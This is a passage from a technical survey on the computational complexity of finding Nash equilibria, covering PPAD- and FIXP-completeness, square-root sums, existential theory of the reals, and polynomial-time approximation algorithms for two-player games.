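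The matching pennies payoffs don't favor either of v's two actions, so a large player chooses between them based only on v's own payoffs. The proportions in which the player divides v's share of the probability between the two actions therefore give v's mixed strategy in an equilibrium of the graphical game.

The game has one large player for each group of small players. In a sum gate, the payoff of w depends on both inputs and on the output, so these four small players must be in different groups. Extra copy gates resolve all other conflicts, so four large players are enough. To reduce the number to three, Daskalakis and colleagues designed another gate for sums and products, in which no player's payoff depends on more than two others. It includes one player with three actions, and its error can be as large as 81ε.

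They also gave a reduction in the other direction. Gates can calculate the expected payoffs in any game with a fixed number of players, so such a game can be turned into a graphical game and then into a three-player game. V. Bubelis had already shown in the 1970s that three-player games are as hard to solve as games with more players.

### Two players and generalized circuits

With only two groups, a small player's payoff could depend on only one other small player, which rules out sum gates of this kind. But a sum can be computed even if its inputs are never chosen at the same time. If Bob earns 1 from some action whenever Alice plays a or b, his expected payoff from it is p(a) + p(b). Only a product of two variables requires two simultaneous choices, and the calculation does not need such products.

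Chen and colleagues therefore go from circuits to two-player games without graphical games in between. They introduced generalized circuits for this purpose. A generalized circuit has K nodes, each with a value between 0 and 1/K. Its gates can set a constant, multiply by a constant, copy, add, subtract, compare, or compute AND, OR or NOT. Each gate requires the value of its output node to be within ε of the result of its operation, and each node is the output of at most one gate.

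Unlike an ordinary circuit, a generalized circuit can contain cycles, so we cannot always calculate its values gate by gate. Finding values that satisfy all the gates at once is a fixed-point problem. For example, suppose that a NOT gate computes node t from node s, and a copy gate copies t back to s. Then s cannot be 0 (false) or 1/K (true). Setting both nodes to 1/(2K) works, because a NOT gate places no requirement on its output when its input is neither close to 0 nor close to 1/K.

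In the two-player game, Alice and Bob each have two actions for every node, so each has 2K actions. Write s and s′ for the two actions that belong to node s. The value of the node is the probability that Alice plays s. Matching pennies with a stake of 2K³ ensures that each player gives the two actions of every node a total probability of 1/K, up to an error of 1/K³. Small additional payoffs represent the gates. For a gate that requires s to equal a + b, they are as follows:

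- Alice earns 1 if she and Bob both play s or both play s′.
- Bob earns 1 for playing s if Alice plays a or b.
- Bob earns 1 for playing s′ if Alice plays s.

If the value of s exceeds the sum of the values of a and b by more than the allowed error, Bob stops playing s. Alice then has no reason to play s, so its value is 0, a contradiction. If the value of s is too small, Bob stops playing s′, and Alice moves all the probability for this node to s. The value of s is then about 1/K, the largest possible value, which is again a contradiction. Bob has the role that the helper w had in the graphical game.

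Every generalized circuit has an approximate solution because the corresponding game has an equilibrium.

### Hardness at accuracy 1/poly(n)

The cube needs exponential accuracy because it has only three dimensions and exponentially many small cubes along each side. Chen and colleagues instead use a grid with about n dimensions and only eight points along each side. This grid still has exponentially many points, about 8^n, but each coordinate needs only three bits, so the game no longer has to distinguish numbers that are exponentially close together.

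The reduction starts with the two-dimensional version, which Chen and Deng had proved PPAD-complete, and repeatedly folds a long side back and forth like a snake. Each fold shortens that side and adds one dimension. For example, a side with 35 points becomes a strip of 15 by 7 points. After a number of folds proportional to n, every side is short. The colours change so that any solution in the folded grid gives one in the original.

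An n-dimensional grid needs n + 1 colours. It also needs a different averaging method, because a lattice with 41 values per coordinate would have 41^n points, too many to evaluate. Chen and colleagues instead take n³ points along a short diagonal, increasing all n coordinates by the same small amount at each step. Each coordinate comes close to a boundary at most once, so at most n of the n³ points are unreliable. With n = 100, this is at most 100 points out of a million. The average movement can then be close to zero only if all n + 1 colours occur.

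For every constant c > 0, it is PPAD-complete to find an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1/n^c in a two-player game with n actions per player. The main reduction proves this only for c = 12, but adding useless actions extends it to every other positive c. For example, increasing the number of actions from n to N = n^120 makes ε = 1/n^12 equal to 1/N^0.1, which proves the case c = 0.1, and the game's size is still polynomial in n. Since 1/ε is polynomial in n, the problem remains PPAD-complete if ε is written in unary.

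Chen and colleagues show that finding just the first (1 + c) · log₂ n bits of each probability in some exact equilibrium is as hard as finding a complete one. Rounding an exact equilibrium to P bits, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 3n/2^P. With (1 + c) · log₂ n bits, ε is 3/n^c, and finding an equilibrium that accurate is already hard.

### Approximation schemes and smoothed analysis

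A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε. For ε = 1/n^c, such an algorithm would run in polynomial time and solve every problem in PPAD, so two-player games have no such scheme unless all of PPAD is solvable in polynomial time. This leaves open the case of constant ε, where an algorithm could take time n^(1/ε), which is polynomial for every fixed ε. Hardness results for constant ε came only in the following decade, and they used stronger assumptions than the hardness of PPAD.

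The theorem also settled a question about smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng had introduced to explain why the simplex algorithm is fast in practice although it takes exponential time on some inputs. Smoothed analysis adds a small random perturbation of size σ to every number in the input, averages the running time over these perturbations, and takes the worst such average over all original inputs. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if the result is polynomial in the input size and 1/σ. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex algorithm has this property. They conjectured that finding two-player equilibria also has polynomial smoothed complexity, and many people asked whether the Lemke–Howson algorithm does.

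Chen and colleagues disproved both conjectures, assuming that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in PPAD. If some algorithm had polynomial smoothed complexity, we could find an ε-Nash equilibrium by changing every payoff by a random amount of at most ε/2 and solving the new game exactly. These changes would shift the expected payoff of each strategy by at most ε/2, so no player could gain more than ε by deviating in the original game. This method would run in expected time polynomial in n and 1/ε, making it a randomised version of the approximation scheme that the theorem rules out.

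Adding a little noise therefore does not eliminate hard games. However, Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta had given a polynomial-time method for two-player games whose payoffs are all random. Smoothed analysis is more demanding because an adversary chooses the game before the noise is added.

### Games with payoffs 0 and 1

The games in these reductions have payoffs of very different sizes, because the stakes in matching pennies must be much larger than the payoffs of the gates. But Timothy Abbott, Daniel Kane and Paul Valiant had shown how to turn any two-player game with whole-number payoffs into one where every payoff is 0 or 1, and whose equilibria give equilibria of the original. Together with the two-player theorem, this implies that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete even with only 0 and 1 as payoffs.

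Finding an approximate equilibrium to accuracy 1/poly(n) is also hard in games with payoffs 0 and 1, a result that *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits to Chen, Teng and Valiant. The paper also cites Vittorio Bilò and Marios Mavronicolas, who proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in symmetric two-player games with payoffs 0 and 1. In a symmetric game, both players have the same actions, and exchanging their choices exchanges their payoffs, as in rock-paper-scissors. One table of zeros and ones describes such a game completely, because the second player's table is the first one's with rows and columns exchanged.

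Chen and colleagues also proved that a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for sparse two-player games, where most payoffs are zero, would make every problem in PPAD solvable in polynomial time.

### What PPAD-completeness means

A polynomial-time algorithm for finding Nash equilibria of two-player games would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD, including computing Brouwer fixed points, Sperner's problem and End-of-Line. Finding ε-Nash equilibria of ten-player games is also in PPAD, so it too could be done in polynomial time.

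The theorem also explains the role of Brouwer's theorem in Nash's proof, which reduced equilibria to fixed points. The new reductions go the other way and turn a suitable Brouwer function into a game whose equilibria give the function's approximate fixed points. Finding equilibria is therefore as hard as finding fixed points of such functions, even though a game seems much more special. The input to the fixed-point problem includes a circuit, while the input to the two-player problem is just two tables of numbers.

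PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness. Nobody knows how to use a fast algorithm for equilibria to solve 3-SAT, and a reduction from 3-SAT would imply NP = coNP. So as far as anyone knows, equilibria could be easy to find even if P differs from NP.

The case that finding a Nash equilibrium is hard depends on End-of-Line being hard. Daskalakis and colleagues support this with the exponential lower bound for algorithms that can only evaluate a Brouwer function, and with oracles relative to which PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm. Neither result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that exploits the structure of the circuits in an instance.

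The result also drew researchers to PPAD. Allyn Jackson, writing in Communications of the ACM, searched a database of mathematical publications and found four computer science papers from 1994 to 2006 that mention PPA or PPAD, and close to 100 since then.

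## From 2007: how the required accuracy and its encoding change the class

The PPAD-completeness proofs cover exact equilibria of two-player games, but for three or more players they cover only ε-Nash equilibria, which can be far from every exact equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010), first presented in October 2007, studies how hard it is to find an exact equilibrium, or at least a point close to one, in games with three or more players.

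The difficulty already appears in the poker game from Nash's 1951 paper. Each of three players puts two chips into the pot and receives one card, which is high or low with equal probability. In turn, they bet two more chips or pass. After the first bet, the other two each match it or fold. Among those who bet, the players with the highest card share the pot. If nobody bets, all three take their chips back.

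In the only equilibrium, the first player bets on a high card with probability α = (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308, and otherwise waits to match someone else's bet. The second player bets on a high card with probability 0.826 and bluffs on a low one with probability 0.044. If both pass, the third player bluffs with probability 0.635. α solves 5α² − 21α + 6 = 0, whose other solution, about 3.9, is too large to be a probability.

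Since the digits of an irrational number never end, finding an exact equilibrium fails the first condition for TFNP, that solutions are short.

### Games built from polynomials

Irrational equilibria are common. In the 1970s Bubelis found a way to turn a polynomial into a three-player game in which one probability must equal a root of the polynomial. Take f(x) = 2x² − 1, whose only root between 0 and 1 is √(1/2), about 0.707. Alice has two actions, and Bob and Carol each choose a number from 0 to 2. The payoffs are as follows:

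- Alice earns 0 from her first action. Her second action pays 2, 0 or −1 when Bob chooses 0, 1 or 2. These are the coefficients of f.
- Bob earns 1 if he and Carol choose the same number.
- Carol earns 1 if she chooses the number after Bob's, where 0 comes after 2. She loses 1 if she matches Bob while Alice plays her first action, and she loses 1 if she chooses 0 while Alice plays her second.

Let p be the probability that Alice plays her first action. Carol's expected payoffs from her three numbers always add up to 0. In an equilibrium each of them must be 0, because otherwise Carol would avoid some number that Bob uses, and Bob would do better by dropping it too. This forces Bob to play 0, 1 and 2 in the proportions p² : p : 1, so Alice's second action earns her (2p² − 1)/(p² + p + 1) on average. If p were above √(1/2), this would be positive, and Alice would never play her first action,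 so p would be 0. If p were below √(1/2), she would always play her first action, so p would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so p must be √(1/2).

Etessami and Yannakakis use this game as a gate. Expected payoffs are averages, so a coefficient of the polynomial can itself be the probability a of some other player's action. Suitable polynomials then give all the arithmetic operations:

| Operation | Polynomial whose root is the result |
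|---|---|
| a + b | x − (a + b) |
| a × b | x − ab |
| a ÷ b | bx − a |
| √a | x² − a |

As long as all the results lie strictly between 0 and 1, the combined game has exactly one equilibrium. A chain of m square-root gates starting from 1/2 gives a number whose minimal polynomial has degree 2^m. The equation for α describes the poker equilibrium concisely, but such equations can be exponentially long for other games.

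### Almost an equilibrium, or near one

One way to approximate an irrational equilibrium is to find an ε-Nash equilibrium. The other is to find strategies in which every probability is within some δ of its value in an exact equilibrium.

Strategies close to an exact equilibrium always form an approximate equilibrium. Suppose a game has k players with n actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. If each probability in an equilibrium changes by at most δ, no player can gain more than 2knδ by switching strategies. This follows from the argument used for rounding an equilibrium. Finding a point near an equilibrium is therefore at least as hard as finding an ε-Nash equilibrium.

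The converse fails even in a trivial game. Suppose one of Alice's actions always pays 0.5 and the other always pays 0.500001. If she always plays the first, she can gain only a millionth by switching, but she never plays it in an exact equilibrium. An ε below one millionth would rule out this strategy, but how small must ε be in general for every ε-Nash equilibrium to be within δ of an exact one?

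With two players, an exponentially small ε is enough, which takes only polynomially many bits to write in binary. To prove this, Etessami and Yannakakis start from any ε-Nash equilibrium. Every action with probability above √ε must earn within √ε of the best one, since otherwise moving its probability to the best action would gain more than ε. Call the other actions rare. They then use linear programming to find strategies within δ of the given ones that minimize a number z, where each rare action has probability at most z and every other action earns within z of the best.

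The given strategies achieve z = √ε. All the conditions are linear, so the smallest possible z is a fraction of modest length. It is therefore either 0 or at least 2^−q, where q is polynomial in the input size. If √ε is below 2^−q, the smallest z must be 0, so there is an exact equilibrium within δ.

With three or more players, the equilibrium conditions contain products of probabilities, which can be extremely small. For example, squaring 1/2 m times gives t = 2^(−2^m). Etessami and Yannakakis build a game in which one player plays two particular actions with probabilities proportional to t and 2t. A fourth player has two actions, one for each of these, and earns 1 if hers matches the first player's choice. In the only equilibrium, she always tries to match the more likely action. If she always tried to match the other one instead, her expected payoff would fall by less than t. The strategies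 would then still form a t-Nash equilibrium, although each of her probabilities would be off by 1, the largest possible error.

With 20 squarings, t is about 10^−315,653. Even in binary, writing such an ε takes more than a million bits, and each further squaring doubles that. A doubly exponentially small ε is always small enough, but writing it would make the input exponentially long. So although finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is in PPAD with ε in binary, this does not give a fast reduction from finding a point near an equilibrium to End-of-Line.

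The same effect occurs with only three players, at a distance just below 1. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simpler argument, using three-player games where all players always receive the same payoff. Even in these games, ε must be doubly exponentially small to guarantee closeness to an exact equilibrium, so the effect does not depend on conflicting interests.

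### FIXP

Etessami and Yannakakis defined the class FIXP for problems like finding an exact equilibrium. For a problem in FIXP, a polynomial-time algorithm turns each input into a bounded region defined by linear inequalities and a circuit that computes a continuous map from the region to itself. The circuit uses gates for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum, with fractions as constants. By Brouwer's theorem the map has a fixed point, and scaling and shifting the coordinates of any fixed point must give a solution.

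Problems in FIXP have strings as inputs but real numbers as solutions, so FIXP is not directly comparable with TFNP or PPAD (*The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium for an n-player extensive form*, 2014). In its discrete counterpart, FIXPₐ, the input also includes an accuracy written in binary, and the task is to find a point within that distance of a solution.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is in FIXP because Nash's rule for adjusting strategies uses only these operations. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that it is also FIXP-complete for three or more players. Their reduction turns any such circuit into a game:

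1. Square roots replace the maximum and minimum gates, since max(a, b) = (a + b + √((a − b)²))/2.
2. The circuit is rearranged so that no intermediate result is negative. Multiplying its values by a tiny number 2^(−2^d), which repeated squaring produces, brings them all between 0 and 1.
3. Each gate becomes one of Bubelis's games, and the outputs serve as the inputs, so an equilibrium must reproduce its own input. Its probabilities then give an exact fixed point.
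4. The resulting game has ten players, and Bubelis's other reduction brings the number down to three.

The PPAD-completeness proof had to extract binary digits from probabilities, using comparison gates that fail when the two values are nearly equal. Here the function to be simulated is already arithmetic, so the proof doesn't need to extract digits or compare values. The theorem also shows that allowing root gates in the circuits doesn't change FIXP, since Nash's rule has none.

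### Square-root sums

Etessami and Yannakakis used the square-root-sum problem to show how hard it is to get near an equilibrium of a three-player game. The problem is to decide, given positive whole numbers d₁, …, dₙ and a whole number k, whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ ≤ k. It comes up in geometry when comparing the length of a route between points with a given limit.

The square-root sum problem is to decide whether the square roots of given integers add up to at most k. For 3, 20 and 23 with k = 11, the sum is 11.000018, so the answer is "no", but five decimal places are needed to see it. Computing more digits always settles the question eventually, but nobody could prove that a polynomial number of digits is enough, and the known bounds allow for an exponential number. Etessami and Yannakakis write that whether the problem is even in NP has been a major open question since the 1970s.

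To reduce it to games, they choose a number R larger than k and larger than the sum of the dᵢ. Root gates produce the numbers √dᵢ/R, and further gates produce their sum and k/R. In the resulting three-player game, which has only one equilibrium, two actions of the first player have probabilities proportional to the sum and to k/R. A fourth player again earns 1 for matching the first player on one of these two actions. She plays the first of them with probability 1 if the sum of the roots is larger than k, and with probability 0 if it is smaller. (A polynomial-time test deals with equality beforehand.)

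In the example with 3, 20 and 23, we can take R = 47. The values of the fourth player's two actions then differ by less than one part in a hundred million, yet her equilibrium strategy depends on which is better. Knowing her probability with any error below 1/2 therefore answers the question. Three players are again enough, and the probability to be estimated is then either 0 or almost 1.

This explains why nobody has shown that finding a point near an equilibrium is in NP, even with an allowed error of 0.49. A short, quickly checkable witness for such a point would also be a witness for the answer to the square-root-sum problem, because it would reveal the fourth player's choice. Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium avoids this obstacle because both choices in the example are acceptable when ε = 10^−8.

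Etessami and Yannakakis also reduced a second problem to finding points near an equilibrium. The problem is to decide whether a circuit that starts from 0 and 1 and adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers has a positive output. Repeated squaring can give the output exponentially many digits. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would let an ordinary computer match, up to a polynomial factor, the speed of one that performs each exact arithmetic operation on fractions of any length in a single step.

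In two-player games, the only difficulty is finding the actions that each player uses. Three-player games have another difficulty, because the square-root-sum problem reduces to finding points near an equilibrium even when the game has only one equilibrium and we know that every player uses every action in it.

### Without multiplication, FIXP becomes PPAD

Linear-FIXP is the subclass of FIXP whose circuits may multiply only by constants, so the functions they compute are piecewise linear. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that Linear-FIXP equals PPAD.

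For one direction, we start with a point that a piecewise linear function moves by an exponentially small amount. Finding such a point is in PPAD. Linear programming can then find the point that moves least on the same piece. As in the proof for two-player games, this smallest movement is a fraction of modest length, so it must be 0, and the point is an exact fixed point with rational coordinates.

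For the other direction, it is enough to express two-player equilibria as fixed points without multiplying variables. Etessami and Yannakakis do this with a rule that adds to each action's probability the payoff it would earn, subtracts the same amount from all of the player's results, and replaces negative numbers with 0. The amount subtracted is the one that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Nash's rule does not work here because it divides by a sum of gains and multiplies each player's own probabilities by payoffs.

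In the restaurant game with p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, Italian would earn Alice 0.3 and Thai 0.35. Adding these to her probabilities gives 1 and 0.65, and subtracting 0.325 from each gives 0.675 and 0.325. The strategies that this rule leaves unchanged are again exactly the equilibria. For two players, an action's payoff is a linear function of the opponent's probabilities, so the rule uses only addition, subtraction, maximum, minimum and multiplication by constants.

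The number of players therefore affects the complexity only because it introduces products of the other players' probabilities into the payoffs. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with every other player, using the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the payoffs, so these products do not appear. Finding an exact equilibrium of a polymatrix game is therefore in PPAD for any number of players.

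### Questions about equilibria with three or more players

Gilboa and Zemel had shown that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium with high enough payoffs. With three players, such an equilibrium may have irrational probabilities, and the decision problem belongs to a class that is probably larger than NP.

The existential theory of the reals consists of all true statements of the form "there are real numbers x₁, …, xₙ such that …", followed by a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (2020) defines ∃ℝ as the class of decision problems that reduce to recognising such statements. NP lies inside ∃ℝ because the equation x(1 − x) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1, and such variables can encode 3-SAT. John Canny gave an algorithm that shows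 ∃ℝ lies inside PSPACE.

Schaefer and Štefankovič proved that it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether a three-player game has an equilibrium whose probabilities satisfy given constraints. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists similar questions, all ∃ℝ-complete with three players. Many remain ∃ℝ-complete for symmetric equilibria of symmetric games.

Changing the question from real to rational numbers may make it undecidable. A three-player game has an equilibrium in which every probability is rational exactly when a certain system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a rational solution. Whether any algorithm can decide in general if such solutions exist is a long-standing open problem.

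The same theory gives an upper bound on the complexity of finding a point near an equilibrium. An algorithm can write the circuit as a system of polynomial equations, with one variable per gate, and determine the probabilities digit by digit by answering yes-or-no questions about the system. This takes polynomial memory and at most exponential time.

### The classes for each accuracy

The table lists the class and the best-known running time for games with a full payoff table, a fixed number of players and n actions per player. "Exponential" means exponential in n.

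| Required accuracy | Two players | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | PPAD-complete; exponential | FIXP-complete; exponential for any polynomial number of digits |
| Within 2^−m of an exact equilibrium, accuracy in binary | PPAD-complete; exponential | FIXPₐ-complete; exponential |
| ε-Nash, ε = 2^−m in binary | PPAD-complete; exponential | PPAD-complete; exponential |
| ε-Nash, ε = 1/n^c in unary | PPAD-complete; exponential, or n^O(log n/ε²) if that is less | PPAD-complete; exponential, or n^O(log n/ε²) if that is less |
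| ε-Nash, constant ε | in PPAD; n^O(log n) | in PPAD; n^O(log n) |

The two columns differ only in the first two rows. Once ε-Nash equilibria are acceptable, additional players no longer change the class.

Writing ε in unary instead of binary leaves the class unchanged, because finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-hard for ε = 1/n^c. The encoding does matter for games where simple step-by-step methods such as gradient descent succeed, since the number of steps they take is polynomial in 1/ε but not in the number of digits of ε.

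When ε is constant, an ε-Nash equilibrium of a game given as a full payoff table can be found in n^O(log n) time. This is quasi-polynomial, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30 and 2^n is about 10^301. If the problem were PPAD-complete for some constant ε, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

Etessami and Yannakakis give an example outside ordinary games, the simple stochastic game, where unary accuracy makes the search easy but the result useless. A token moves along the edges of a graph. Chance picks the next edge at some vertices, a player who wants the token to reach a target picks it at others, and an opponent picks it at the rest. The value of a vertex is the probability that the token reaches the target from there if both sides play optimally. Each value is the maximum, minimum or weighted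 average of the values of the next vertices, so finding the values is a piecewise linear fixed-point problem and belongs to PPAD.

Suppose we set every value except the target's to 0 and apply these rules repeatedly until no value rises by more than ε. The values never fall and never exceed 1, so with n vertices this takes at most about n/ε rounds, which is polynomial if ε is written in unary. But the resulting numbers may be far from the true values, even though they almost satisfy the rules. Anne Condon had asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find the values within even a constant error such as 1/2, and this was still open when Etessami and Yannakakis wrote their paper.

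### How the game is written down

The number of bits in the payoffs matters only if the accuracy is very high. We can round every payoff to within ε/4 and find an (ε/2)-Nash equilibrium of the rounded game, which is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original. Payoffs with O(log n) bits are therefore enough when ε = 1/n^c. Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete even when every payoff is 0 or 1.

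A full payoff table for many players is so large that even brute-force search can take close to polynomial time in its size. Suppose there are k players with two actions each, and ε is constant. By the rounding argument, some ε-Nash equilibrium lies on a grid where each probability is a multiple of about ε/(4k), so trying every grid point takes k^O(k) steps. If the table has size N, then k is at most log₂ N, and the running time is N^O(log log N), slightly more than polynomial.

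Nash's poker game is again a good example of a game with a short description. Nash and Shapley, in *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, count 81, 100 and 256 pure strategies for the three players, where a pure strategy fixes a decision for every situation. A full table would need more than six million payoffs. But each player faces only eight situations, so eight probabilities describe a strategy. There are eight deals and 13 sequences of bets, so the game can unfold in only 104 ways, and an expected payoff is a sum of 104 terms.

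Other short descriptions have the same advantage. A polymatrix game with 30 players and two actions each needs 3,480 numbers instead of the 32 billion in a full payoff table, and a player's expected payoff is the sum of their expected payoffs against each other player. In a graphical game with few neighbours per player, the sum runs over the neighbours' combinations of actions.

If a polynomial-time algorithm computes expected payoffs from the game's short description, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is in PPAD, even when ε is written in binary. This follows from a general theorem of Etessami and Yannakakis, which covers every family of functions that can be evaluated in polynomial time on rational inputs and whose Lipschitz constants are at most exponential in the input size. Under this assumption about payoffs, Nash's function meets both conditions.

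Computing expected payoffs can be infeasible when a game is described by a circuit that outputs the payoffs for any combination of actions. Suppose φ is a 3-SAT formula with k variables and z is an additional variable. For each of these k + 1 variables, a player chooses true or false and plays matching pennies against a partner, so both values have probability 1/2 in an equilibrium. Another player, Alice, can bet that "z or φ" is true, which pays 1 if she is right and 0 otherwise, or decline for a fixed payoff of 1/2 + 2^(−k−2).

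If φ is unsatisfiable, "z or φ" is true with probability exactly 1/2, so Alice declines. If φ has a satisfying assignment, the probability is at least 1/2 + 2^(−k−1), so she bets. An exact equilibrium of this game, or an ε-Nash equilibrium for some exponentially small ε, therefore shows whether φ is satisfiable. Finding either kind of equilibrium is thus NP-hard, and the problem cannot be in TFNP unless NP = coNP. No polynomial-time method is known for checking a proposed equilibrium.

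Writing ε in unary removes this obstacle. A computer can estimate an expected payoff to within about ε by simulating the game a number of times proportional to 1/ε², which takes polynomial time if ε is in unary and exponential time if it is in binary. A randomized algorithm can therefore check an ε-Nash equilibrium in polynomial time when ε is in unary. Finding one is still PPAD-hard for some constant ε, even if every player has only two actions, according to a proof by Rubinstein that Deng and colleagues cite.

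| Description of the game | Exact equilibrium | ε-Nash equilibrium | Best-known time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table, two players, payoffs in binary | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete for ε = 1/n^c | exponential; n^O(log n) for constant ε |
| Full table, two players, payoffs 0 and 1 | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete for ε = 1/n^c | exponential; n^O(log n) for constant ε |
| Full table of size N, many players, two actions each | in FIXP | in PPAD | N^O(log log N) for constant ε |
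| Polymatrix game | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete, even for some constant ε | exponential |
| Graphical game, few neighbours | FIXP-complete | PPAD-complete, even for some constant ε | exponential |
| Circuit that outputs payoffs | NP-hard | NP-hard for ε in binary; PPAD-hard for some constant ε | exponential |

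## 2003 to 2026: algorithms for approximate equilibria

*Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* (Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, 2003) gave the quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for finding an ε-Nash equilibrium when ε is a fixed constant, such as 0.1. Polynomial-time algorithms are known only for larger constants. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, any pair of strategies is a 1-Nash equilibrium, and researchers try to make ε as small as possible.

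### Sampling from an equilibrium

Take an exact equilibrium of a game between two players, Alice and Bob, with n actions each. Draw k actions at random from each player's strategy, allowing repeats. Each player then picks uniformly from their own list, so an action drawn three times has probability 3/k.

The expected payoff of each of Alice's actions against Bob's list is an average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean equal to the action's payoff against Bob's exact strategy. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the average is off by ε/2 or more with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2). The same bound holds for Bob's actions. The players have 2n actions in total, so the probability that any of their payoffs is off by that much is at most 4n · e^(−kε²/2). If k is larger than 2 ln(4n)/ε², this probability is below 1, so there is a pair of lists for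 which every error is below ε/2.

Every action on Alice's list was a best response in the exact equilibrium, where it earned some amount v. Against Bob's list it earns at least v − ε/2, and no other action earns more than v + ε/2. The same argument applies to Bob, so the two lists form an ε-Nash equilibrium. Each player's payoff is also within ε/2 of what they earned in the exact equilibrium.

This sampling requires already knowing an equilibrium, but a computer can instead check all pairs of lists of length k. There are at most n^(2k) pairs, so the running time is n^O(log n/ε²).

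For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, k must be 1,659, so each list has more entries than the player has actions, and there are about 10^1,525 pairs of lists. Trying every pair of sets of actions that the players might use would find an exact equilibrium sooner, in about 10^602 trials. The list search has fewer cases only in games with more than about 7,000 actions per player, and at that size both methods need about 10^4,200 trials. Lipton and colleagues state their theorem with a larger constant, k = 12 ln n/ε², which is 8,290 in this example.

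The theorem extends to any fixed number of players, but the lists grow roughly with the square of that number. *Simple approximate equilibria in large games* later showed that for constant ε and m players with n actions each, a length of order log m + log n is enough. If the number of actions per player is also constant, this gives an algorithm that takes N^O(log log log N) steps on a payoff table of size N.

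Suppose each payoff table in a game has rank r, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows. Lipton and colleagues proved that the game then has an exact equilibrium in which each player uses at most r + 1 actions. If r is constant, a computer can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time.

### Three steps to ε = 1/2

In 2006 Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Approximate Nash Equilibria*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 1/2 that takes three steps:

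1. Pick any action i for Alice.
2. Find Bob's best response j to i.
3. Find Alice's best response k to j.

Bob plays j, and Alice plays i and k with probability 1/2 each.

Alice plays k half the time. Since k is a best response to j, she can gain by deviating only in the other half, and by at most 1 there, so her total gain is at most 1/2. Bob's action j is a best response to i, so he can gain only when Alice plays k, and his total gain is also at most 1/2.

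In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and 1/2 for a tie, suppose Alice starts with rock. Bob's best response is paper, and Alice's best response to paper is scissors. Alice then plays rock and scissors with equal probability, which earns her 1/2 against paper. Playing only scissors would earn her 1, a gain of exactly 1/2, so the analysis cannot be improved.

The example also shows that the result may not be a good well-supported equilibrium, in which players use only actions that earn within ε of their best one. Alice plays rock half the time, although it earns 0 and scissors earns 1. Progress on well-supported equilibria has been slower. The first polynomial-time guarantee, 2/3, came in 2010, and Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reduced it to 1/2 in 2023.

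No algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2 if it considers only strategies that use fewer than about log n actions. The proof uses a game in which each combination of actions gives 1 to a randomly chosen player and 0 to the other. For any small set of the opponent's actions, a player usually has some action that beats all of them. At least one player earns 1/2 or less on average, and could earn 1 by switching to such an action.

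### A zero-sum game as a starting point

In 2007, Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou reduced the guaranteed approximation error to about 0.382 in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria*. Bosse, Byrka and Markakis achieved the same guarantee with a single linear program in *New Algorithms for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*.

The algorithm uses linear programming to find an equilibrium (a, b) of the zero-sum game in which Alice earns her original payoff minus Bob's. If neither player can gain more than 0.382 by deviating from (a, b) in the original game, the algorithm stops.

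Otherwise Alice switches to a best response a′ to b, which raises her payoff by g. In the zero-sum game the switch cannot help her, so Bob's payoff must also rise by at least g. Bob therefore earns at least g with b against a′ and can gain at most 1 − g by deviating. He then plays his best response to a′ with probability q and b the rest of the time. Now he can gain at most (1 − q)(1 − g) by deviating, and Alice can gain at most q. With q = (1 − g)/(2 − g), both bounds equal q, which is below (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382 whenever g is above it.

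By tuning this algorithm, Bosse and colleagues brought the guarantee down to 0.36392.

### Descending to a stationary point

Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis treated the search for an equilibrium as a problem of minimizing the larger of the two players' regrets. A player's regret is the most that player can gain by deviating, so both regrets are 0 at an equilibrium. At each step, their algorithm uses a linear program to find the change of strategies that reduces the larger regret fastest.

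The larger regret is a convex function of each player's strategy when the other player's strategy is fixed, but it is not convex in both together. The descent can therefore stop while the regrets are still large, at a stationary point, which is a pair (a, b) where no small change reduces the larger regret. Suppose both regrets there equal g.

The linear program then also provides a certificate that no direction helps. It consists of a best response a′ to b, a best response b′ to a, and a weight ρ between 0 and 1, with two consequences:

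- If Bob plays b′, Alice earns at least g/ρ more from a′ than from a.
- If Alice plays a′, Bob earns at least g/(1 − ρ) more from b′ than from b.

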